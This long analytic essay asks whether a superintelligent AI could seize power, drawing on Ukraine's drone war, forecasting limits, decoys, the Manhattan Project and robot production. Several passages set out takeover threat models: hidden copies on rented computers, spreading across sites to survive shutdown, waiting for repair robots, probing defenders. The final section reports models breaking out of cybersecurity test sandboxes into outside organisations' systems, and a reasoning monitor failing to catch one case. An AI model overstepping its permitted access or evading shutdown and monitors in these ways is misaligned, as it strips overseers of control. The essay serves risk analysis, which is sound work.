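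Kostiuk and colleagues write that in 2024 even simple navigation and aiming software raised drones' hit rates against moving vehicles and dug-in troops, compared with manual control, but they don't say by how much. They also report that drones caused less than 10% of casualties in 2022 and more than 70% by 2025. AI accounts for little of that increase, because annual production rose from thousands of drones to millions over the same period, and people flew most of them by hand.

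At the end of 2025, people rather than AI still decided whom to attack. Kostiuk and colleagues found that AI was most useful for sorting through drone video and satellite images so that commanders could act sooner. Ukrainian units attacked with groups of three to eight drones rather than large autonomous swarms, because communications were unreliable. Kostiuk and colleagues nevertheless predict that the first side to use AI guidance on a mass scale will have the advantage.

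### Interceptors and the arithmetic of volume

In February 2024 a Ukrainian unit used an FPV drone to destroy a fixed-wing drone in the air for the first time. Interceptor drones have since become an important part of Ukraine's air defence, largely because they are cheap. Molloy puts the price of one at $1,000 to $5,000, compared with hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars for an air-defence missile. The Shahed, the long-range drone that Russia sends against cities and power stations, costs about $35,000.

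Ukraine intercepted 92% of Shahed-type drones in May 2026, counting all methods of defence. *Innovation Under Fire* (Phachulia, 2026) cites Ukraine's defence minister as giving rates of nearly 90% for drones and about 80% for cruise missiles. An attacker can respond to these high rates by launching more drones. If Russia launches 500 drones and Ukraine stops 92%, 40 get through. If Russia launches 1,000, Ukraine has to stop 96% to keep the number at 40, which means halving the share it misses.

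### How long a round takes

The recent round of adaptation with the clearest dates began in October 2025 and took two to three months. According to an article for the think tank CEPA, Russian armoured vehicles advanced under thick fog, which blinded the ordinary cameras on most Ukrainian drones. In early November the vehicles broke into the fortress city of Pokrovsk. Ukraine then fitted thermal cameras, which can see through fog, to a large share of its drones. Russia's average gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four by the end of the month. The cameras may not explain all of the fall, since Russia was also losing tens of thousands of soldiers a month.

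In the same article, the drone analyst Samuel Bendett puts the usual cycle at two weeks to three months. One of Molloy's interviewees says changes happen weekly, and Molloy gives four to six weeks for major modifications to long-range drones. These estimates measure different things, since a unit can change a drone's software in days, but putting a new camera on thousands of drones takes much longer. Even three months is shorter than the eight months Germany needed to field its first usable receiver against centimetric radar.

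Fast feedback accounts for much of this speed. *Scaling Innovation* (Rácz and Ogryzko, 2026) describes small workshops near the front, where engineers update software or design a new part as soon as soldiers ask for it. Good ideas mattered too, but each side captured and copied the other's equipment so quickly that being first rarely brought a long lead. Feedback mostly decided the rounds of adaptation that needed a change of settings or software. Production was more important when a countermeasure needed a new component, and money limited production. Rácz and Ogryzko report that Ukraine was using only about 55% of its capacity to make weapons.

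### Survival or stalemate

Horowitz and colleagues argue that innovation is helping Ukraine defend itself and even regain ground. Ukrainian forces retook 78 square miles in five days in February 2026, after a year of Russian gains. Uncrewed boats helped Ukraine, which had hardly any navy, drive Russia's fleet away from Ukrainian export routes. Russia responded with barriers, patrols and interceptor drones. Ukraine then responded with boats that carry missiles and smaller drones.

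Other evidence supports the view that adaptation produces stalemate. Kostiuk and colleagues describe an air battle of "mutual denial", in which neither side can control the sky and any movement on the ground is deadly. Phachulia writes that constant jamming makes every technological advantage temporary. Horowitz and colleagues themselves doubt that Ukraine's improvements will bring a settlement closer while Vladimir Putin refuses to negotiate.

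Both readings fit the evidence, because Ukraine is the weaker side but is defending, and a stalemate lets it survive. An attacker who wants control of the world needs much more than a stalemate. Insurgents can sometimes win by outlasting a foreign army, as the Taliban did when the Americans left Afghanistan in 2021, but humans fighting such an attacker would have nowhere to withdraw to.

Ukraine's survival has also depended on outside money and parts that an AI acting alone might not get. The European Union has agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion, and in 2025 about 38% of Ukraine's drones still relied on Chinese components. An AI that adapted as quickly as Ukraine could lose if its suppliers realised who was buying and stopped selling to it.

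### If only one side has AI engineers

In Ukraine, both sides rely on human engineers, who often use AI tools, and neither side has a large cognitive advantage. The table gives invented figures for a new hardware countermeasure that takes human engineers 42 days, to illustrate where AI engineers would save time.

| Step | Human engineers | AI engineers | What the step still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
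| Noticing the problem | 4 days | 4 days | Reports from the front |
| Diagnosing it | 8 days | 2 days | Recordings or captured equipment |
| Designing an answer | 12 days | 1 day | Computing power |
| Field trials | 6 days | 6 days | Real drones, jammers and weather |
| Making and fitting it | 12 days | 12 days | Factories, parts and transport |
| Total | 42 days | 25 days | |

The side with AI engineers could make about five changes in the time its opponent made three. If the change were a software update that took one day to install, the totals would fall to 31 days for the opponent and 14 for the AI side, making the AI side more than twice as fast. AI might also shorten the other steps by examining video of every lost drone or by using simulations to rule out bad designs before a trial. But even if noticing the problem took one day and trials took three, the hardware change would take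 19 days, 12 of them for production and delivery.

A steady lead of this kind would be more dangerous than a single invention. The slower side could copy what it captured, as the Ukrainians copied the fibre-optic drone, but it might always be copying the previous version. AI engineers could also design several countermeasures in advance and switch between them before their opponents understood the first. This would work best with software, because countermeasures that needed new hardware would compete for the same factories.

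The slower side could also disrupt the steps that AI engineers can't do by thinking alone. It could jam or destroy the drones that send back video, bomb the factories, or hide how well its own defences work. If it switched off its best jammer whenever it suspected a drone was being tested, the AI engineers might mass-produce a drone that passed every test but would fail against that jammer in battle.

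## What better reasoning cannot find out

If defenders hide how their best jammer works, the AI engineers trying to beat it can't work that out by thinking harder unless other evidence points to the answer. A planner can also have every relevant fact and still run out of time. Someone who knows the distances between 1,000 towns has enough information to find the shortest route through them all, but may not find it before the lorry has to leave. Better reasoning helps directly with problems like this one, but it helps with missing facts mainly by suggesting where to look.

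### How slowly forecasts lengthen

Weather is the standard example of a chaotic system, in which small errors soon spoil a forecast. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, reports that after about ten days, detailed atmospheric simulations predict worse than historical averages do.

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Ten days contain five doublings, so the error must have started at 1/32 of the level that makes the forecast useless. Halving the starting error allows one more doubling, which adds two days:

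forecast horizon = doubling time × log₂(useless error ÷ starting error)

| Starting error | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| Today's | 10 days |
| 2 times smaller | 12 days |
| 32 times smaller | 20 days |
| 1,000 times smaller | 30 days |
| A billion times smaller | 70 days |

A forecast for a year ahead would need a starting error more than 10⁵³ times smaller. A superintelligence could build a better model of the atmosphere and learn more from existing instruments, but this would probably extend its forecasts by days or weeks.

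Approximate knowledge of a chaotic system's present doesn't give even approximate knowledge of its distant future, and quantum physics rules out perfect measurement. Heninger and Johnson use these points to answer the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that a mind that knew every force and position in nature could calculate the whole future. They add that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If this affects whole brains, some human behaviour may be unpredictable in principle, which would make people harder to manipulate. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much chaos in neurons affects the whole brain.

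Manipulating people often takes much less than predicting how one person will behave, though. A fraudster who emails 100,000 people only needs to know that a few hundred will reply. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path isn't, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed.

### AI forecasters and the best humans

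Chaos theory shows that forecasting has limits, but not how close people are to them. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close. The forecasting site Metaculus has tested AI systems against professional forecasters since 2024. The table gives the score of a team of the best AI systems, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score below zero means the professionals did better.

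| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The two gaps in 2026 are small enough to be due to chance. Metaculus based the spring result on 99 questions. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

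A second comparison comes from ForecastBench, a public leaderboard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. But the institute had to extrapolate from human forecasts made in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but some of its objections in *Not So Fast* are serious. The superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. One older model's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices it saw, so it was mostly copying what human traders already believed. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by August no forecaster on ForecastBench, human or AI, had reliably beaten market prices.

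AI systems seem to have caught up partly by gathering more information. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Much of this advantage comes from finding published facts, so it would be smaller against an opponent that kept its plans secret.

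Nobody knows how much further AI forecasters can improve. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander gives a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. He also compares forecasting with chess and other fields to estimate, very roughly, how good the best possible AI would be. When a prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that later happens, he estimates that this AI would on average have given it between 54% and 62%.

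### Political and military questions

More capable models forecast better overall, but there is much less evidence that they do so in politics and war. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models descriptions of simulated cities, epidemics and rival civilisations, then reran each simulation 1,000 times to estimate the true probability of each event. Across all tasks, the correlation between general capability and forecasting accuracy was 0.86.

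In the strategy game Freeciv, where five civilisations compete and fight, the correlation fell to 0.18 on questions whose true probability was between 5% and 95%. No model beat the base rate, which was how often the same thing happened in other games. The average squared gap between forecast and true probability was 0.103 for the best model and 0.074 for the base rate. The models used little reasoning, which may have held them back. The base rate also drew on games that the models hadn't seen, so this result partly shows the value of past observations, which are scarce in a new kind of war.

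Greater capability can make some forecasts worse. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models for a range of possible values instead of a yes or no. When forecasting far ahead, the more capable models did worse on series that grew explosively and might then collapse, because they predicted that the growth would continue. One model's forecast of Brazilian inflation in the 1980s mentioned that a currency reform might stop the rise, but its central estimate was about seven million times too high. But the later study by Lee and colleagues found that more capable models gave better ranges in Freeciv at every forecasting distance, so the effect may depend on details of the test.

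Studies of real conflicts are few and mostly use older models. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares two language models with a simple statistical formula that used eleven numbers about recent events but not the name of the country they came from. In the conflicts with the most news coverage, the formula caught all five escalations that GPT-4o missed, though the formula's score implies 17 false alarms. *Prediction Arena* (2026) reports that models generally won fewer than half their bets on political markets.

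A planner also needs to know what would happen *if* it did something. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year ago, and that experts think these systems are still behind the best superforecasters. In Freeciv, after learning a new fact, models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount. They did better at predicting the effect of a vaccine in the epidemic simulation, where the rules of transmission were known. Greater capability may therefore help more where models understand the mechanism than where they have to guess how rivals will behave.

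### Sensors, decoys and NP-hardness

An army trying to find its enemy has to combine reports from satellites, radars and drones. Heitzenrater and colleagues at RAND point out that this task is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every case of it could also be used to solve a huge family of other difficult problems quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists think none exists.

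Suppose a satellite, a radar and a drone each report 10 vehicles, and an analyst has to work out which reports refer to the same vehicle. There are about 13 trillion ways to match the three lists. With 20 vehicles, there are about 6 × 10³⁶. A computer that checked a trillion of these a second would need 13 seconds for 10 vehicles and far longer than the age of the universe for 20.

Real programs don't check every possible match. If the vehicles are miles apart, a program can rule out almost all of the matches immediately. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so it doesn't show that a typical battlefield is too hard to understand. A commander also usually needs a good answer rather than the best one. NP-hardness becomes more relevant when an opponent tries to create hard cases, for instance by parking decoys among real tanks. If a decoy looks exactly like a tank to every sensor, though, no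 amount of computing will tell them apart, because the finder lacks the information needed to do so.

Enough decoys can defeat even good detection software. Suppose an army hides ten tanks among 90 decoys, and the enemy's software flags 90% of the tanks and 10% of the decoys. It flags nine of each, so half its targets are real. If the army puts out 900 decoys, the software flags nine tanks and 90 decoys, and only one target in 11 is real. To get back to half, the software's error rate on decoys would have to fall from 10% to 1%. The outcome then depends on whether the decoys cost less than better sensors and the missiles wasted on decoys.

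Heitzenrater and colleagues propose using AI to run such deceptions continuously. According to ScienceBlog, the software would direct physical and electronic decoys, send fake radio messages and move troops when no satellite was overhead. It might also reveal some real forces to add confusion. Successful deceptions such as the phantom armies before D-Day have often depended on talented amateurs.

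### Thicker fog

The RAND report's argument about deception builds on earlier work by Edward Geist, one of its co-authors. In *Military Deception* (War on the Rocks, 2019), he and Marjory Blumenthal called AI systems used for deception "fog of war machines". They expect AI to increase the fog of war, the uncertainty that commanders face in battle, because most of what sensors collect will be irrelevant, noisy or deliberately false. Military planners often expect more sensors and better software to remove that uncertainty. According to the bookseller krainaksiazek.pl's summary of his later book, Geist thinks deception can make even the smartest agent self-destructively stupid, and that AI will favour "those who seek to confound".

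Some evidence supports this. War on the Rocks' *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* reports that an earlier plan to connect all of an army's sensors and weapons produced what one commentator called a "fog of systems". *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that news stories made language models' forecasts worse on some subjects, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours. An enemy could plant rumours for them to find. But newer models may be harder to fool, and this evidence doesn't show that a much more intelligent system would be as easy to deceive as a person.

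Geist's argument is less reassuring when the AI is the one hiding. Power stations and government offices have known addresses, while an AI could keep copies of itself on rented computers under false names. A thicker fog of war would then make it harder for people to notice a takeover attempt. The AI would lose some of this protection once it needed factories, which are large and use a lot of electricity.

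### Deceiving, avoiding prediction and probing

A smarter side might also be better at deception. It could work out what its opponents already believed and give them evidence for it, as the British prisoner did when he encouraged the Germans to blame their own radar receiver. Deception needs fewer facts than detection, because the deceiver already knows which tanks are real.

A planner can also avoid relying on forecasts. In the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader argues that a superintelligence asked to solve a problem would choose plans that didn't depend on predicting anything unpredictable. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without a weather forecast by measuring the temperature and responding. An AI might likewise prepare for several outcomes, or take control of whatever it couldn't predict. Both need resources, however, just as a thermostat needs a heater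 powerful enough for the coldest night.

The smarter side can get missing facts by probing. It could fly a cheap drone towards a border to see which radars switch on, or steal $10 to find out how a bank responds. Better reasoning makes each probe more useful. Suppose an attacker has to find out which of a million possible configurations a defender is using. Trying one configuration at a time would take about half a million tests on average, but if each yes-or-no test rules out half of those left, 20 are enough. Even a perfect reasoner can't guarantee success with fewer than 20, because 19 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 524,288 possibilities.

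Probes take time and may reveal the attacker. If each of the 20 probes had a 5% chance of alerting the defender, the attacker would have about a 36% chance of finishing unnoticed. Defenders can also feed a probe false information. Practising on a private copy of the defender's software, as in the earlier bank example, avoids the risks of being noticed and being misled.

### What headquarters doesn't know

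Heitzenrater and colleagues expect armies to keep using mission command rather than have an AI direct every unit, even one with ample computing power. Under mission command, senior officers set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. According to ScienceBlog, the researchers argue that a lack of information limits central control more than a lack of brainpower does, because headquarters and units at the front each know things the other doesn't.

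If a unit reports a collapsed bridge to headquarters, and the message and the reply each take 30 minutes, the unit will be acting on hour-old information however quickly headquarters thinks. If the situation changes every 20 minutes, a mediocre officer at the bridge may make better decisions than a brilliant one far away. Faster communications would shorten the delay, but an enemy can jam them, and a central planner still can't use information that nobody at the front thought to report.

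An AI could reduce the problem by putting a copy of itself in every unit. Each copy would have the same skill, and perhaps the same goals, so it would need fewer instructions than a human officer. But copies that lost contact would still see different parts of the battle and might get in one another's way.

### Where more reasoning stops helping

Extra reasoning soon stops helping in noughts and crosses. The game has only 5,478 possible positions, so a child can learn replies that guarantee a draw, even against a superintelligence. Extra reasoning also soon stops helping in contests that depend mainly on facts nobody can get, such as betting on the weather a month ahead.

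The gains from better reasoning last much longer in mathematics and in finding software flaws, where the problem contains most of the information needed to solve it and a computer can check each attempt immediately. In chess, too, better play continues to bring gains long after people have lost any hope of winning on equal terms, as the engine Leela's results when it starts without a rook suggest. In war, diplomacy and politics, reasoning helps most where the stronger side can test its ideas often and easily.

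The gains available in a contest can also run out. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten) reports a founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on a prediction market. The same growth over another seven months would have produced more than $100 billion, but the founder didn't expect it because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

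The value of a small advantage in prediction also depends on whether it can be spread over many separate bets. Suppose an AI is right 60% of the time on questions where its opponent is right 50% of the time. Over 100 separate small bets, the AI has about a 97% chance of being right more than half the time. But if a plan fails unless ten such judgements in a row are correct, the AI succeeds about once in 165 attempts and its opponent about once in 1,000. The AI could therefore get rich through many small trades or thefts, but a plan to seize power that depended on a long series of political guesses would still almost certainly fail.

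## How long designs take to become machines in number

An AI that couldn't predict its opponents well enough to outmanoeuvre them might instead build something they couldn't stop. Germany did this in 1944 with the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. It arrived faster than sound and nobody could shoot it down, but it had almost no effect on the war. Eleven months after the first V-2 attacks, the United States used the atomic bomb, which Japan couldn't stop either, and Japan surrendered within days.

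### The atomic bomb and the V-2

The German army began its rocket programme in the early 1930s, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare. Smithsonian magazine's *Wernher von Braun's V-2 Rocket* dates the first successful flight to October 1942 and the first use in combat to September 1944. Germany launched about 3,000 V-2s, according to *The Myth of the German "Wonder Weapons"* by the museum curator Michael Neufeld (2020). Each carried about a ton of explosive, so together they delivered about a fifth of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Crews could aim the V-2 only at a large urban area, and it cost at least ten times as much to make as the V-1, a slower flying bomb.

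The V-1 caused the Allies more trouble than the V-2, partly because they could fight it. By August 1944, two months after the first V-1s hit London, British gunners were shooting down far more of them, but the defence tied up guns and aircraft. The Allies spent much less on stopping the V-2 because they had no way to stop it. In the earlier formula, which multiplies monthly gain by response lag, the V-2 had a very small gain and a lag that outlasted the war.

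V-weapons also took resources from other production. Weapons and Warfare cites an American estimate that making them in 1944 and 1945 used as many resources as building 24,000 fighters, two-thirds of a year's aircraft production. New weapons also competed with one another for factory space. Smithsonian magazine's *Wonder Weapons and Slave Labor* (2020) says the V-2 factory had to give up half its tunnels to a plant that made engines for the Me 262 and another jet.

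The table compares the atomic bomb and the V-2. The bomb's dates come from *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), a US Department of Energy history, and its cost comes from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. The historian Alex Wellerstein estimated the workforce from hiring records in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). The V-2's death toll comes from the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *V-2 with Meillerwagen*. The cost comparison comes from *World War II German V-2 Program*, which cites a high estimate.

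| | Atomic bomb | V-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Discovery of fission, December 1938 | Army rocket programme, early 1930s |
| First successful test | July 1945 | October 1942 |
| First use | August 1945 | September 1944 |
| Number used in the war | 2 | About 3,000 |
| Workforce | About half a million people in all | Largely forced labour |
| Cost | $1.9 billion at the time | Perhaps 50% more than the bomb, including the V-1 |
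| Effect | Japan surrendered eight days after Hiroshima | Almost 3,000 deaths in England and probably more in Belgium, with no strategic result |

The bomb's effect on Japan's surrender is hard to isolate. American bombers had already burned much of Tokyo, and the Soviet Union declared war on Japan two days after Hiroshima. Fear of a German bomb had started the project, but Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test. Neufeld thinks that even if German physicists had produced a design, Germany could hardly have built the huge plants needed to make a bomb while Allied bombers attacked its industry. An AI with a perfect design but no secure factories would have the same problem.

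### Which steps better thinking could have shortened

The bombing of Hiroshima came 80 months after the discovery of fission. Construction of the first reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, which made plutonium for bombs, began 56 months after the discovery. Better thinking could have shortened much of those 56 months. Scientists and officials took three years to decide that a bomb was practical, and President Roosevelt approved the project in January 1942. The discovery itself might have come four years earlier, since the physicist Enrico Fermi had split uranium in 1934 without realising it.

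Better thinking would have helped less in the last 23 months or so before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945. Workers needed 13 months to build the first Hanford reactor. Uranium had to spend about three months in a reactor, and operators then used remote-controlled machinery to separate the plutonium in concrete buildings 800 feet long. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received its first plutonium from Hanford in February 1945, five months before the test.

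Los Alamos accounted for only 4% of the project's cost. Hanford and Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, accounted for 84%, and one plant at Oak Ridge cost seven times as much as Los Alamos. At its peak in June 1944 the project employed 125,310 people, most of them building or running plants. In the *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), the general who ran the project explains that managers built three major plants because they expected at least one method of making bomb material to fail. None did, and the methods of enriching uranium worked best in combination. A better designer who foresaw this in 1942 might have saved some of the work by building less.

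Once the plants were running, bombs followed quickly. On 10 August 1945 Groves expected another to be ready within about a week, according to The President and the Bomb's *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*. *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945* gives his forecast of three bombs in August, rising to seven in December. The Soviet Union didn't test a bomb of its own until 1949, although a spy at Los Alamos had been passing it secrets. Most of the delay in making a radically new weapon may therefore come before its first use, when opponents may not know it exists, and they can then take years to respond. The United States didn't try to conquer the world during its four-year monopoly, so we can't tell from this case whether a more ruthless owner could have.

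### What had to wait for a test

The two bombs needed different amounts of testing. In the Hiroshima bomb, a gun fired one piece of uranium into another. Groves thought a full-scale test unnecessary, and the bomb worked without one. The other design used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides, and nobody could be confident it would work until it was tested. In April 1945 Groves expected it to explode with the force of 4,000 to 6,000 tons of TNT, but the test in July released the equivalent of about 20,000 tons.

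Los Alamos had also planned a gun-type bomb using plutonium. It dropped the design in July 1944 after finding that plutonium from a pilot reactor gave off enough stray neutrons to make the bomb fizzle. A better theorist might have suspected the problem earlier, but measuring how many neutrons reactor-made plutonium gives off required building a reactor and making some.

A mathematical proof doesn't have to be manufactured, so a computer can check it as soon as it exists, as proof-checkers did with the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Drugs take longer because they have to be tested in animals and people. If a drug takes three years to design and six to test, an AI that designed it in a day would cut the total from nine years to about six. Choosing better candidates could save more effort than designing them faster. If one drug in ten passes its trials, a company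 has to test ten on average to get one that works. If AI raised the rate to one in two, the company would have to test only two on average.

Some tests can run side by side, but others have to wait for earlier results. If a weapon needs 12 successive tests and each takes three weeks to prepare, testing takes 36 weeks however fast its designer thinks. With good simulations, the designer might need only four tests, which would take 12 weeks. Tests also warn opponents. British intelligence detected the German rocket programme in spring 1943, and bombers attacked its research centre that August with only partial success, more than a year before the first V-2 hit London.

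### Robot production in 2026

Robots could eventually replace the workers who build and run plants like Hanford. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates current robot output and its growth.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for annual output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
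| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The growth in humanoids may not last. It started from a tiny base, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, because few of the machines can do much useful work. The number of factory robots, which already pay for themselves, is growing more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts 5 million of them in 2025, up 9% in a year. At that rate the number would double in about eight years. China's stock grew faster, doubling between 2021 and 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025).

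Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work and demand soared at the end of 2027. A new factory would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. The scarcest parts would be reducers, precise sets of gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs six of one kind, and the world makes about 3 million of that kind a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if none went to other products. Denain and Rivière conclude that factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

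Even the lowest of these figures is 125,000 humanoids a month, about as many as the people who worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak. But Denain and Rivière assume three years of open effort by companies all over the world, with human engineers in charge, and they leave out the effect of robots building robots. Some robotics firms already use clever software to do precise work with simple grippers. An AI might similarly redesign humanoids to need fewer scarce gears, but it would still have to wait for the factories.

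### Robots that build robots

Factories today can make more machines but not more workers, so extra machines soon stand idle. If robots could do all the work, the economy could make its own workers, and growth would compound. In the argument for an "industrial explosion", physical output would then keep doubling, much faster than it ever has.

Suppose machines, mines and power stations worth $100 million produce $80 million of new equipment a year, while $10 million of the old equipment wears out. If the owner reinvests everything, the stock grows by 70% a year and doubles in about 16 months. If half the output is weapons instead, growth falls to 30% and doubling takes about 32 months. An AI building an army would therefore expand its industry more slowly.

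The time a growing stock takes to reach a target also depends on where it starts:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target stock ÷ starting stock)

If an AI starts with 16,000 capable humanoids, as many as the world made in 2025, their number must double about six times to reach a million and about 16 times to reach a billion.

| Doubling time | Time to reach 1 million | Time to reach 1 billion |
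|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12 years | 32 years |
| 1 year | 6 years | 16 years |
| 6 months | 3 years | 8 years |
| 1 week | 6 weeks | 16 weeks |

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates the economy's doubling time from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He uses the mathematician John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow. With American production methods of 2017, Binder gets a doubling about every year, or somewhat under two years after allowing for construction time. The calculation assumes no new technology except AI that can do any human job at a competitive cost, which Binder says current systems are not close to.

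Binder expects a slow start, because today's economy has few of the machines that make machines. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the next. Mining is only about 1% of output, so higher mineral prices would hardly slow growth. Energy matters more, because replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would push the doubling time closer to two years.

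Robots in laboratories are still much slower than people, but this may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make little difference, because they would be such a small part of total output. This finding applies less well to unreliable robots than to slow or expensive ones. Germany's first jet engines needed an overhaul every few flight hours, and robots that broke down as often would spend much of their time repairing one another.

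Some researchers think growth could become much faster. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought discuss three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without people, and finally factories build things atom by atom. They also discuss the case for industry doubling every week. In Ukraine, a round of countermeasures takes between two weeks and three months. If an attacker's industry doubled every week, defenders could face a force several thousand times larger by the end of a three-month round. Bacteria can double in under an hour, so rapid self-copying is physically possible. But they copy themselves from ready-made nutrients, and nobody has built a machine that can make all its own parts, including chips.

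Yearly doubling would leave far more time to respond, but it could still change the balance of power between states. A country with a fifth of the world's production would match all the others together after two years if their production did not grow. Binder points out that a two-year head start would give the leader four times as much production. If it all went into similar weapons, the leader's force would be 16 times as strong under Lanchester's square law. An AI would benefit from this growth if people had already put it in charge of the industry, which is what those who expect an economic takeover without conflict predict. An AI that started with a few thousand stolen robots would remain a weak and conspicuous manufacturer for years.

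### What an AI needs to keep running

Until robots can do the work of keeping it running, an AI depends on people for its survival. It needs chips, constant electricity, and people to repair what breaks. A single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. The journalist Timothy Lee argues in the newsletter Understanding AI that few if any robots can fix power lines or underground cables, or replace failing servers.

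These needs become urgent at different speeds. If a tenth of an AI's working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 59% of the original chips would still work after five years. But a power cut would stop the AI as soon as its batteries and generator fuel ran out. If an AI killed or disabled most people before it had its own repair crews, it would probably soon lose the grid, so it has a strong reason to wait until it has those crews.

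Binder thinks that tasks robots can't do would matter little. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That is a good argument about economic growth, but those workers could refuse to help a hostile AI. If their task was repairing the power grid, their refusal would stop the whole system.

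Workers can refuse only if they know whom they are working for. In the discussion of his essay, Lee imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the mental capacity of a million workers. He doubts that it could build an army in secret, because a large factory needs permits, local officials want to meet the chief executive, and workers who realised they were making killer robots would report it. The Manhattan Project is a partial counterexample. Americans learned only in August 1945 that its plants and workforce were comparable to the car industry's, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. But the project had the president's backing, wartime censorship and the legal power to take land, and it still failed to keep its secrets from Soviet spies. To build an army in secret, an AI would need a government to protect it, or factories whose products looked harmless.

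Readers of the essay suggest ways to preserve this dependence on people. One proposal would ban robots with human-level dexterity, arguing that inspectors can more easily see what a robot's hands do than whether it has a wireless connection. Another would allow repair robots only under the control of someone on site, who might run up to ten at once. Both rules would be expensive, and a country that ignored them could gain an advantage over those that followed them.

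Spreading an AI across many places would make it harder to switch off. If copies were running at 1,000 sites and people found and closed 95% of them, 50 would remain. Those copies would have far less computing power and might struggle to work together, but they could wait and try again. Human reliance on AI is probably the greater weakness. A data centre that runs a hostile AI may also run a hospital's records or a bank's payments, so closing it would hurt the people it was meant to protect. If a power company had also let AI run its control room, staff trying to cut power to the data centre might depend on the AI to tell them which switches to open.

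## Acting through computers, people and robots

Until an AI has its own robots, it has to act through other people's computers, through people it persuades or pays, or through machines that somebody else owns. Researchers and companies measured all three routes in 2026, and some of the results show how quickly defenders reacted.

### Break-ins during tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic added a fourth case in September. In these tests, the models were instructed to break into a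 fictional target and were wrongly told that they had no internet access.

The earliest of the three July cases dated from April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed. The fourth dated from January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed some records. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. By contrast, when one model published a harmful software package, the public repository's automatic security system removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 outside computers had run it.

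Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so the models had finished long before the people responsible knew there was a problem. Once Anthropic started looking, it found the three July cases within a day, but diagnosing them took longer. In July Anthropic thought the cases were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models treated the internet as part of a simulation in their written reasoning. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers replayed the most serious case and made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

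In Anthropic's tests, its new systems for blocking dangerous actions in real time reliably caught this behaviour. But a monitor that reads models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. This is a small example of how a defender's tool can fail without being disloyal.

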